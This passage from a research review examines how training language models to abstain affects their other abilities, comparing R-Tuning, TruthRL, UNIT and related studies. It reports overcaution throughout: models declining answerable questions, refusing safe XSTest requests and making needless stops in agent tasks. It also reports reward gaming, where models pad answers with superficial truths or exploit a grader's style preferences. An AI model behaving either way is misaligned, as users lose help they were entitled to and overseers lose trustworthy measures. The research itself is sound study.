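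The figures don't prove that the R-Tuning model's answers got worse. It gave wrong answers to 6.4% of the problems, and the original model failed to solve 17%, so the original could have missed all of those problems too. But the R-Tuning model would then have to be attempting mostly hard problems and declining easy ones, the opposite of what the training is meant to teach.

Plain fine-tuning is a useful control because it has no abstention targets. It lowered the score by 66.7 points, entirely because the model's answers got worse. Per hundred problems, R-Tuning gave 13.9 fewer right answers and 77.3 fewer wrong ones than plain fine-tuning. If R-Tuning reduced the model's ability by a similar amount, most of its refusals were on problems it could no longer solve. Those refusals would be reasonable given the trained model's ability, even though they count as mistakes when judged against the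 original model's.

The model trained with TruthRL declined only 2.7% of the mathematics problems, compared with about half of the factual questions when it had no documents. Its mathematics score rose by 1.6 points, which could be due to chance if Wei and colleagues used GSM8K's standard test set of 1,319 problems. The comparison also lacks a version trained with the binary reward, so it can't show whether the abstention reward affected arithmetic.

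### Whether the answer format caused the damage

Plain fine-tuning and R-Tuning train a model on reference answers, which for factual questions are usually a name, a date or a short phrase. Most GSM8K problems take several steps of arithmetic, so a model that has learned to reply immediately with a short answer would fail many of them even if it could still do each step.

The version whose training targets contained the model's own reasoning comes close to testing this explanation, because it shared R-Tuning's labelling rule, learning rate, batch size and single pass through the data. It lost only 3.5 points on GSM8K, so neither fine-tuning on CRAG nor including abstentions in the targets is enough to cause a large drop in arithmetic accuracy.

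However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of format, because the new targets contained reasoning and were also in the model's own words. Either difference could have protected the score, the second because training on text to which a model already assigns high probability changes its parameters less. This version also barely learned to abstain, even on factual questions, so its result can't establish what would happen to a model that did learn to abstain this way. The TruthRL model learned to abstain while writing its own reasoning and kept its arithmetic accuracy, but it was trained with reinforcement learning.

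The results on factual questions fit the format explanation less well. If fine-tuning mainly stopped the model from reasoning, accuracy should fall more on questions that combine several facts than on questions about a single fact. Without documents, plain fine-tuning cut correct answers from 43.9% to 30.8% on Natural Questions, where most questions need one fact, but only from 34.0% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, where they need several. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since a model can sometimes guess the answer to a HotpotQA question without combining the facts.

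A more direct test would make the R-Tuning model write out its reasoning before answering. If it then solved about 80% of the problems, the training would have changed how it replies but not its ability to do arithmetic. For now, the format is the most likely cause of the worse answers, but the refusals also depend on the abstention labels, because plain fine-tuning produced no refusals.

### The early claim of a low cost

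In the first broad test of side effects, *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang and colleagues concluded that teaching a model to abstain carries only a low "alignment tax", the loss of abilities when developers train a model towards some other goal. They chose 55 kinds of request that differ from factual questions, including summaries, emails, stories, computer code and advice, and gave Llama-2-13B-chat 1,320 such requests.

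Two language models, GPT-4 and Auto-J, rated each response from 1 to 10. Auto-J is a 13-billion-parameter model built for judging responses. The table gives the average ratings before training and after two of the recipes.

| Version | Auto-J, all requests | GPT-4, all requests | Auto-J, code | GPT-4, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.56 | 8.62 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| Abstention labels and confidence in words | 5.54 | 8.61 | 4.52 | 5.70 |
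| One example per sampled response | 5.52 | 8.56 | 4.61 | 5.69 |

The overall averages barely changed, but GPT-4's ratings for code fell by about 0.4 points under both recipes. Code made up only 5 of the 55 kinds of request, or 120 prompts, so the drop hardly affected the average. Yang and colleagues don't discuss the drop. It could be noise or something that only GPT-4, the stronger judge, could detect, since Auto-J's ratings for code fell slightly under one recipe and rose slightly under the other.

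The training recipes were also mild. They used the model's own correct answers as targets for known questions, and a learning rate one fifth of the one Wei and colleagues used for R-Tuning. The small loss in capability therefore fits the idea that training a model on its own words does less damage to its other abilities. However, the test requests included no exam questions, which would have revealed a loss in mathematics. Yang and colleagues also removed the instruction that permits "I don't know" from these prompts, which may have prevented unwarranted refusals.

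They did keep that instruction for MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. The original 13B model got 47.2% right, and both recipes raised this to 49.9%. Fine-tuning on answers alone raised it to 49.3%, so the gain probably had little to do with abstention.

After MMLU questions were added to the training data for the recipe with one example per sampled response, the model scored 33.7%, 13.4 points below the original model. Refusals can explain the whole drop, because the model declined questions that had contributed 21 points to the original model's overall accuracy. Someone who saw only the benchmark score might have concluded that the model had lost knowledge.

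### Results on general benchmarks

Later work tests more abilities with standard benchmarks. The largest set of results comes from Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained two Qwen3 models on real user requests that call for factual content. A response scores 1 if a checking model finds no conflict with retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" conflicts with nothing, so it scores as high as a right answer. A model trained on this reward alone could learn to abstain on everything, so the training relies on a penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent that.

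Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, combined several kinds of training data, including trivia questions, mathematics problems and requests for long answers. They made a quarter of the mathematics problems unanswerable. For short answers, a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right exceeds 10%, compared with 50% in TruthRL.

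The table is a partial list of scores before and after training, in percent. The AIME rows, which use problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Chen and colleagues. The larger model is MiMo-7B for AIME and Qwen3-8B elsewhere. Item counts are the usual test set sizes, except for PopQA, and a dash means that several versions of the benchmark are in use.

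| Benchmark | Items | Larger model | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 805 | 54.7 → 53.9 | 41.7 → 43.0 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult open-ended requests) | – | 18.7 → 17.9 | 12.6 → 12.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 541 | 87.2 → 85.2 | 86.1 → 84.7 |
| PopQA, answer required (facts) | about 500 | 20.2 → 20.6 | 16.4 → 16.4 |
| GPQA, answer required (advanced science) | – | 48.2 → 48.8 | 44.2 → 42.6 |
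| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 62.4 → 66.4 | 60.9 → 58.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 1,319 | 92.8 → 93.4 | 91.1 → 90.7 |
| Minerva (harder mathematics) | – | 80.7 → 82.3 | 82.8 → 83.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 164 | 83.5 → 86.1 | 85.5 → 84.6 |
| MBPP (code) | – | 67.4 → 67.6 | 65.7 → 65.0 |
| AIME 2024, final answer graded | 30 | 49.2 → 66.6 | 62.5 → 55.0 |
| AIME 2024, reasoning summary graded | 30 | 49.2 → 65.0 | 62.5 → 62.5 |
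| AIME 2025, final answer graded | 30 | 39.2 → 49.2 | 50.0 → 43.3 |
| AIME 2025, reasoning summary graded | 30 | 39.2 → 52.5 | 50.0 → 47.5 |

The PopQA count is an inference from the published percentages, which are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 questions.

Chen and colleagues tested two models on ten benchmarks. After abstention training, 9 of the 20 scores rose, 10 fell and one stayed the same. No score fell by more than 2.4 points. The average rose from 61.6% to 62.2% for the 8B model and fell from 58.7% to 58.2% for the 4B model. A high score also limits how many questions a model could have refused. For example, the 8B model got 93.4% of the GSM8K problems right, so it cannot have declined more than 6.6% of them.

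Chen and colleagues monitored these benchmarks during training and stopped if any score fell by more than 10%, so the table reports versions of the models already screened for large losses. The results show that a model can learn to abstain and keep its other abilities, but not how often this would happen without such monitoring.

IFEval showed the clearest drop in both models, though the drops were small. Abstention is probably not the cause. Chen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for general quality, as rated by another language model. This training did little to make them abstain, yet it lowered IFEval scores by 5.0 points for the 8B model and 11.8 for the 4B model, far more than training them to avoid false claims did.

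Abstention training made the 8B model withhold some correct answers but caused no net loss of knowledge. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", the trained model declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Its overall accuracy fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When prompted for a best guess instead, it scored slightly above the original model on both, although it could still have lost some facts and gained others.

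On AIME, MiMo-7B gained between 10 and 17 points, while Qwen3-4B lost up to 7.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that further training made Qwen lose some of its skill because their mathematics data was worse than the data Qwen's developers had used. They still conclude that learning to refuse does not harm other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's scores.

Each test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and Qwen's largest loss is about two problems. The published scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so Qwen may have declined some problems after practising on unanswerable ones. MiMo's gains are also hard to attribute to learning to abstain, because the training included answerable mathematics problems. On TriviaQA, MiMo learned to avoid wrong answers within about 40 training steps, but its share of right answers rose substantially only after that, so learning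 to decline and learning to answer better were at least partly separate.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. Supervised fine-tuning and a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses raised refusals to between 84% and 95% in one condition. The researchers detected no change in accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, and no wrongful refusals on a control set of harmless questions. They note that their tests may have been too imprecise to detect a small change. Some responses mixed a refusal with an answer, so a high refusal rate did not always mean that the model had fully abstained.

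In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, whether models kept their general ability and factual accuracy depended on the order of two rounds of training. Models lost much of both when they learned first to refuse harmful requests and then to decline questions they couldn't answer. The reverse order preserved both. The researchers chose that order partly for its scores on MMLU and GSM8K, so the reported models were again selected partly for retaining general ability.

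### What happens without the instruction to abstain

Many of these tests used prompts that did not invite the model to abstain, and whether a model abstains can depend on that invitation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on prompts, half of which told it to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, meaning it no longer correctly declined any of them.

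By comparison, their main models correctly handled 74% to 97% of unanswerable questions across two benchmarks. The researchers infer that the model had tied refusal to the instruction rather than learning to recognise unanswerable questions in general. They recommend that developers who want cautious refusals put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before a user's request.

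If Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning here, as they did in their main experiments, then without the instruction the model may have declined too rarely for the reward to strengthen that behaviour. They don't state which model they used or how many questions they tested, and they report the result for one training set-up. Other set-ups may produce abstention that persists without an instruction.

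This dependence on the instruction could protect other abilities, since a developer could leave it out of prompts for mathematics or writing. It also weakens the evidence that abstention training does little harm to other abilities, because Yang and colleagues' helpfulness test omitted the instruction, and Chen and colleagues required an answer on the two knowledge benchmarks. These tests can detect damaged skills, but they may miss refusals that users would encounter in a product whose system prompt always permits "I don't know".

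A fuller test would run the original and trained models on each benchmark both with and without the abstention instruction. If the trained model's score dropped only with the instruction, that would suggest off-target refusals, while a drop in both conditions would suggest lost skill. Researchers would also need to count refusals, because an instruction to be cautious can change how a model answers even without training. The original Llama-2 chat models, for example, lost many correct answers on TriviaQA when they were allowed to abstain.

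### Long answers

Abstention is harder to measure in a long answer because the model can omit a doubtful detail without declining the request. Researchers usually split the answer into claims and check each one. Accuracy is then the share of claims that are correct, so a shorter answer can score better even if it tells the user less. The number of correct claims is a better measure of how much information the user has lost.

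In Chen and colleagues' test on biographies, training reduced the average number of claims in a Qwen3-8B response from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in wrong claims. The model's responses to AlpacaEval requests also got shorter, but the judge preferred them about as often as before.

Wang and colleagues' results on LongFact, a set of requests for detailed factual answers, were less favourable. When they graded only the final answer, Qwen3-4B's average response shrank from 22.6 claims to 11.2, while the share of correct claims rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. The average number of correct claims therefore fell from 20.3 to 10.8, a loss of about five correct claims for each wrong one removed. When they also graded a summary of the model's reasoning, the loss was smaller, leaving 14.3 correct claims.

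The results on the two tests probably differ partly because of how much the models knew at the start. Most of the claims in the original biographies were wrong, so the models had many errors to cut. On LongFact, about nine in ten claims were already right, so a model that became generally more cautious would mostly lose correct details.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Stick to What You Know*. They questioned a base model about each claim in the answers of an instruction-tuning dataset and removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently. If too little remained to answer the request, the training target could become a refusal. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 examples edited this way and compared it with a version trained on the unedited answers.

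| | Biographies, unedited | Biographies, edited | WildHalu, unedited | WildHalu, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals out of 500 | 4 | 252 | 2 | 55 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| Share of claims supported (%) | 36.0 | 56.2 | 76.6 | 84.2 |
| Supported claims per answer given | 10.2 | 10.3 | 16.2 | 13.8 |

WildHalu questions cover real people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The last row of the table is calculated from the others. On biographies, the model lost nearly all the information by declining requests, since the answers it still gave contained as many supported claims as before. On WildHalu, the answers also became less detailed. The model probably declined mostly obscure subjects, which would tend to raise the average for the rest, so the last row may understate how much detail was lost.

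Becker and colleagues found that almost all of the model's refusals were about subjects on which the ordinary version made things up, although it also declined some well-known subjects in WildHalu. They report that the model largely kept its general abilities. Their method differs from ordinary abstention training because it changes what the model learns to claim across many kinds of request, and refusal is only one possible result.

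### Dialogue and agent tasks

Even fewer tests cover conversation. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and IFEval use single requests, and only 2 of the 55 kinds of request in Yang and colleagues' test were chat or role-play. None of these tests measures whether a model that has declined one question becomes more likely to decline the next, or whether it can recover when the user supplies the missing information. A model that abstains too readily might therefore do well on isolated questions and still be frustrating to talk to.

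The benchmarks in the table above also leave out agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, such as searching files or running code, to reach a goal. A low rate of off-target refusals could matter much more in these tasks. If a model had a 1% chance of wrongly declining at each of 50 independent steps, it would decline at least once in about 39% of tasks. Whether that ended the task would depend on whether the surrounding software let the model try again. A model can also make the opposite error, guessing a missing file name or account number, and may then act on the guess. A useful test would count completed tasks, needless stops and harmful guesses separately.

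## Training recipes that keep general ability

How much general ability a model keeps after abstention training depends heavily on the recipe. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with Llama, R-Tuning nearly wiped out the model's arithmetic score, while TruthRL preserved it. The two recipes differ in reward, training targets and algorithm, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference protected the score. Other experiments change fewer things at once, but some of them study fine-tuning in general, and their results may not fully apply to abstention.

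### Scoring the whole response

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of training a model to avoid false claims, using the same user requests and starting models. Their own method uses a binary reward, which a response earns only if nothing in it conflicts with retrieved documents. Another method, VeriScore, splits the response into claims and bases the reward on the share that the documents support.

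They also tried three other methods. One rewards general quality, as rated by a language model. Another fine-tunes the model on the most factual of eight responses it wrote before training. The third uses direct preference optimization on pairs of the model's more and less factual responses. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Mean of ten general benchmarks |
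|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning on its most factual responses | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Preference pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Rewarding the share of supported claims made long answers almost as accurate as the binary reward did, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. Nearly all of the decline was on open-ended requests. The mean score on the eight benchmarks other than AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard fell by only 0.4 points, and scores for code and grade-school mathematics barely changed. For Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval score fell by only 3.3 points.

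If a response makes nine supported claims and one false one, the continuous reward is 0.9, and the model can raise it to 0.95 by adding ten obvious truths. The binary reward stays at 0 until the model removes the false claim. Chen and colleagues report that the model trained on the continuous reward drifted towards general, superficial statements.

The reward that prevented the drop in open-ended answer quality combined a binary score with a check of the whole response. Quality still fell when the researchers turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a cut-off at 0.5. It also fell when they penalised only contradicted claims but kept scoring claim by claim, because the model learned to make true but less relevant statements. Rating the whole response from 0 to 10 failed too, because the checker gave certain styles higher scores and the model exploited this.

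The comparison was uneven because Chen and colleagues trained with the continuous reward for only 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to limit its damage to other abilities. With equal training, the gap in false claims might have been smaller and the gap in general ability larger.

### Penalties for drifting from the original model

Chen and colleagues rely on a drift penalty to keep the model from satisfying the binary reward with empty replies. Training maximises

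average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to:

original probability × e^(reward/β)

With β = 0.001, earning a reward of 1 instead of 0 multiplies a response's relative probability by e^1000. The ideal solution is therefore the original model with its wrong responses removed and the rest scaled up to 100%. If the original model answered a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 60% of the time and abstained 10% of the time, the ideal solution would answer correctly 75% of the time and abstain 25% of the time. The penalty keeps right answers three times as common as abstentions, although both earn the same reward.

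A real model can't reach this ideal on new questions, because it doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. The strength of the penalty, β, also matters more than the formula suggests. Chen and colleagues found that the model wrote short, uninformative replies when β was 0.001 but stayed informative when it was 0.003. The ideal solution is practically the same for both values, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. They used 0.001 for their main 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model, so the strength needed may vary between models.

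A drift penalty cannot rescue every reward, since it loses its force as a model approaches full abstention, as Che and colleagues proved.

### Why training on a model's own responses preserves more

Reinforcement learning can preserve other abilities even without a drift penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a reward for success and no drift penalty. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

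A training method can seem harmless only because it taught the model very little. To avoid this, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task. Scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly constant as the model improved through reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

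Some abstention recipes preserve a model's other abilities but have little effect on the behavior they target. Chen and colleagues' supervised model kept most of its general ability, but its false claims fell by only one percentage point. Wei and colleagues' model trained on its own reasoning kept its arithmetic ability but barely learned to abstain.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task:

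KL = sum over responses of *p*₀ × ln(*p*₀/*p*)

Here *p*₀ is the original probability of a response and *p* is its probability after training. For example, a model might originally answer a question 90% of the time and abstain 10% of the time. The KL is about 0.37 if training moves the model to an even split, and about 3.8 if it moves the model to 99% abstention.

To test this explanation, the researchers took a small network that could recognise digits and clothing and retrained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of a 4. Supervised training could make the network label every 4 as a 0, whereas reinforcement learning let it keep labelling a 4 as a 4. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and a similar curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in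 the language models.

The experiment also included a control network, trained by supervised learning on labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to its original behaviour. It forgot even less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. Another network, fine-tuned on the reinforcement-trained network's responses, forgot roughly as much as that network did. Supervised training can therefore preserve other abilities if its targets are close enough to what the model would already produce.

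Reinforcement learning could preserve general ability better than supervised fine-tuning because the model learns from its own current responses, or because training pushes it away from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these explanations separately on the chemistry task. Training only on correct answers sampled from the current model preserved other abilities about as well as GRPO. Training that used another model's wrong answers as negative examples caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own current responses. Shenfeld and colleagues note that Lai and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning but attributed it to negative examples.

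None of these tasks involved abstention, and the language models had only 3 billion parameters. Che and colleagues' collapsed model may be an exception to the pattern, because its behaviour on easy questions changed greatly while it retained the answers. They did not test its other abilities, so the two results don't directly conflict.

A developer could also restrict how training changes the network, for example with a low-rank adapter, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The evidence that this would help is weak. In the digit experiment, the size of the parameter change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how the researchers measured it. They didn't train any adapters, and all their methods produced full-rank changes, so their results can't show whether restricting the rank would reduce forgetting.

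### Mixing unanswerable problems into reasoning training

Reinforcement learning can preserve most of a model's abilities but still damage its ability to abstain if the training data give it no reason to do so. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement fine-tuning could cut a model's refusal rate by more than 80%. The model then confidently answered unanswerable questions.

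To restore a model's tendency to refuse unanswerable questions, researchers in one study added mathematics problems with missing or ambiguous information to its training data. When these made up 10% of the data, the model regained much of that tendency, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The effect carried over to other kinds of mathematics and to factual questions. The control was the same kind of training without the unanswerable problems, so those problems probably caused the recovery.

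Keeping the share of unanswerable problems small also reduces the incentive to refuse everything. Suppose a right answer and a warranted refusal each score 1, and everything else scores 0. If 10% of problems are unanswerable, a model that always refuses scores 0.1 on average, while one that always answers and solves a fraction *p* of the solvable problems scores 0.9*p*. Refusing everything scores higher only if *p* is below about 11%. If half of the problems were unanswerable, refusing everything would score at least as high as answering everything, even if the model solved every solvable problem.

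Wang et al. and Liang et al. used similar data, with mixed results for general ability. Such training teaches a model to check the question rather than its own knowledge, but in Shi et al.'s experiment it transferred to factual questions, which suggests that the two skills overlap.

### Rewriting examples instead of deleting or upweighting them

Developers could also change how often a model abstains by editing a small part of its ordinary instruction data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same 64,000 instruction examples in the same order, and altered 1,600 of them (2.5%).

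They chose the examples with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more during training:

influence = −(gradient of the target behaviour) · *H*⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss)

The target behaviour was the average log-probability that the models assigned to suitable abstentions on 300 questions they should decline. *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, and the researchers approximated it because the full matrix is too large to compute. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should encourage abstention, and a negative score means that it should discourage abstention.

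Luo and colleagues took the examples with the most positive and most negative scores and either deleted them, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses with abstentions. They made the same changes to randomly chosen examples as a control.

Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Models trained on the rewritten responses declined to answer 7 to 21 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than models trained on the unedited data. Rewriting random examples produced an increase of 0 to 5 points.

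This increase came with more unwarranted abstentions. After the researchers rewrote the examples with the most negative scores, the largest model, OLMo2-7B, declined 63.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 46.9%. But the share of its abstentions that were warranted fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining on about 70% of all questions both before and after the rewriting. Across all four models and both sets of examples, this share changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, so rewriting made the models more willing to abstain but did little to improve their overall judgement.

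The choice of examples helped limit where abstention increased. The gains were largest on questions with unknown answers or false premises, which made up most of the target set, and much smaller on subjective questions and questions with missing context. Random rewriting had a weaker effect that was more even across question types.

Luo and colleagues tested general ability only on the smallest model, OLMo2-1B. Its scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, hardly changed. Its GSM8K score was 38.7% with the unedited data and between 35.5% and 37.1% in the six rewriting conditions, which included random examples and responses that encouraged compliance instead of abstention. Any loss in mathematics therefore probably comes from the short stock responses rather than from abstention. It could also be chance, since all six conditions are compared with a single unedited baseline. Luo and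 colleagues don't report these scores for deleting or upweighting examples, so their results can't be used to determine which kind of edit preserves ability best.

### The order of knowledge and safety training

Most released models also learn to refuse harmful requests, and this safety training can interact with abstention training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares abstention training followed by safety training, the reverse order, each stage alone, and a single run on the combined data. The abstention stage used CRaFT, Zhu and colleagues' method for reducing over-abstention. The safety stage used FalseReject, a dataset meant to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests while still helping with safe ones that look unsafe.

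The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The last column shows how often the model refused the safe requests in XSTest, a test of excessive caution.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 19.8 | 26.4 |
| Knowledge only | 65.5 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 8.7 | 59.6 |
| Safety only | 57.4 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
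| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 66.6 | 57.5 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 35.3 | 42.2 | 8.3 | 74.8 |
| Both together | 55.4 | 52.3 | 37.9 | 14.2 | 16.0 |

Training on knowledge before safety preserved the model's mathematical ability and most of its correct answers, while the reverse order damaged both. Training on the same data in a single stage produced MMLU and GSM8K scores between those of the two orders.

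Training on knowledge first also worked better for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, though the advantage was smaller. Training on safety first lowered their MMLU scores by 7.5 and 10.9 points but their GSM8K scores by only about 2 points. With knowledge first, both models improved on GSM8K. They also gave 18.6 and 10.8 fewer wrong answers per hundred TriviaQA questions, and lost less than one right answer per hundred.

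For Llama, the safety stage raised the GSM8K score from 42.3% to 66.6%. Safety examples are unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic, so the knowledge stage had probably suppressed the skill without erasing it. The structured reasoning in FalseReject might also have brought back longer, step-by-step replies. The paper does not separate refusals from wrong answers on GSM8K, so its results don't show which of these changes mattered more.

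The researchers suggest that safety training first makes a model broadly less willing to respond, so the knowledge stage can't teach it to abstain selectively. Llama's results only partly fit this explanation. Safety training alone raised its refusals on TriviaQA from 17% to 32% but lowered its refusals of safe requests from 26% to 12%. Most refusals of safe requests appeared only after the knowledge stage. A simpler explanation is that CRaFT makes the model too cautious and FalseReject corrects this if it comes last.

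If that explanation is right, the result is specific to these two datasets, and a safety dataset with fewer examples of safe requests might not repair the damage. The published comparison also has only one result per model and order.

### Keeping the answer and listing its doubts

A model can also admit uncertainty without withholding its answer. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes UNIT, a method that teaches a model to answer in full and then list the claims it is unsure about.

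1. GPT-4o splits each response to an information-seeking request into separate claims.
2. An uncertainty score, calculated from the probabilities that the original model gives to the words of a claim, ranks the claims.
3. The most uncertain quarter go into a "reflection" section at the end of the response, which otherwise stays unchanged.

The main control was Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the same responses without the reflections. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the uncertain claims from the training responses instead of adding reflections. This made the model's answers more truthful but less helpful, and adding more data from a set chosen for helpfulness had the opposite effect. UNIT was meant to avoid this trade-off.

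The researchers tested the models on biographies and on the unusual subjects in WildHalu. After removing the reflections, they compared the answers with the control's across nine mixtures of training data. Neither helpfulness nor truthfulness changed significantly, but with so few comparisons, the tests could have missed a moderate change. Individual results also varied. In one mixture, 67.6% of the UNIT model's claims on WildHalu were true, compared with 77.4% for the control.

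The reflections did little to help find errors. Wu and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims the model lists and the share of true claims it leaves out. Random listing scores 50%, and UNIT scored between 50% and 55%. For example, a model that lists 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones scores 54%. A reader who checked only the listed claims would miss most of the errors.

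The uncertainty score was the main obstacle. Even predicting the score perfectly and using the best cut-off would have given a balanced accuracy of only about 62%. UNIT-trained models were usually better at predicting which claims would be scored as uncertain, with a balanced accuracy of 59% to 72% in all but one mixture.

Wu and colleagues tested only information-seeking requests, so their results don't show whether the method preserves mathematical or coding ability. They also acknowledge that the method leaves false claims in the answer and may give users more to check.

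### Which ingredients have independent support

Training on the model's own responses has the broadest support. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the mechanism directly. They report that Lai and colleagues found the same advantage for reinforcement learning but explained it differently. Wei and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to abstain, with little or no loss in mathematics.

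Results from several groups also support separating the answer from the decision to withhold it. The main version of R-Tuning improved the answers themselves, UNIT caused no significant loss of helpfulness, and training for accuracy and then filtering by confidence matched TruthRL's risk. Because these studies measured factual answers, none of them shows that this separation protects unrelated skills.

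Three groups found that training models on unanswerable problems makes them refuse more often when they should, but the groups disagree about how it affects other abilities. The evidence for a drift penalty is also mixed. Chen and colleagues needed one to keep replies informative, while Shenfeld and colleagues preserved old skills without one.

The other three ingredients are the binary check of the whole response, the rewriting of influential examples, and knowledge training before safety training. Each is supported by only one group's experiments. The order of training is the easiest for another group to test, because it requires no new data or reward.

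## What released models show

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. *DeclineCraft* describes an outside test that compares three finished models with abstention training, each with the model it started from. Training on pairs of better and worse responses taught Trust-Align 3B and 7B to answer only when retrieved documents contain the answer. Abstain-R1, the 3B model discussed earlier, learned to abstain on questions with missing information.

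### Three abstention-trained models and their originals

The test has 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The researchers saved the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and gave the models five passages from that copy with each question. The copy contains the answers to 700 questions. The other 300 concern later additions to the game, such as copper horse armour, so the right response is to admit not knowing. Replying that no such armour exists doesn't count as an abstention, because the model can't check that claim. Three language models graded the answers and gave half marks for partly correct ones.

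The table gives the results in percent. The original models' attempt rates and Abstain-R1's attempted-answer accuracy are calculated from the published figures. Both accuracy columns cover only the answerable questions.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Attempted-answer accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 35.7 | 97.6 | 50.3 | 49.1 |
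| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 43.6 | 52.2 | 22.7 |
| Abstain-R1 3B, own prompt | 87.7 | 73.1 | 61.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 57.0 | 95.7 | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 | 42.7 | 57.4 | 24.5 |

The Trust-Align models attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions, and they were about as accurate on those as the original models were on the questions they attempted. The originals scored only 43.2% and 52.4% on the questions that the trained models declined. Given their overall accuracy, the originals must have scored about 56.7% and 65.3% on the rest, so the trained models had kept the easier questions. This should have raised the trained models' attempted-answer accuracy 7 or 8 points above the originals' overall accuracy, but they answered those questions less accurately than the originals did, which roughly cancelled the gain.

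On those same easier questions, however, the trained models scored 52.2% and 57.4%, about 4.5 and 7.9 points below the originals. Each score is based on only about 300 questions, so chance could explain much of the smaller gap. Refusals still caused most of the drop in overall accuracy. The 3B model lost 26 points, about 24 from declining questions and 2 from worse answers. The 7B model lost about 30 points from declining questions and 3 from worse answers.

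Trust-Align models are trained to abstain whenever the documents don't contain the answer, whereas *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory. This difference can explain only a minority of the refusals. The five passages included the one on which the question was based for 91% of the answerable questions, leaving about 63 without it. The 3B model declined 395, including at least 330 for which it had the relevant passage, perhaps because it couldn't find the answer there. The original model's score of 43% on the declined questions suggests that many were hard even with the right passage.

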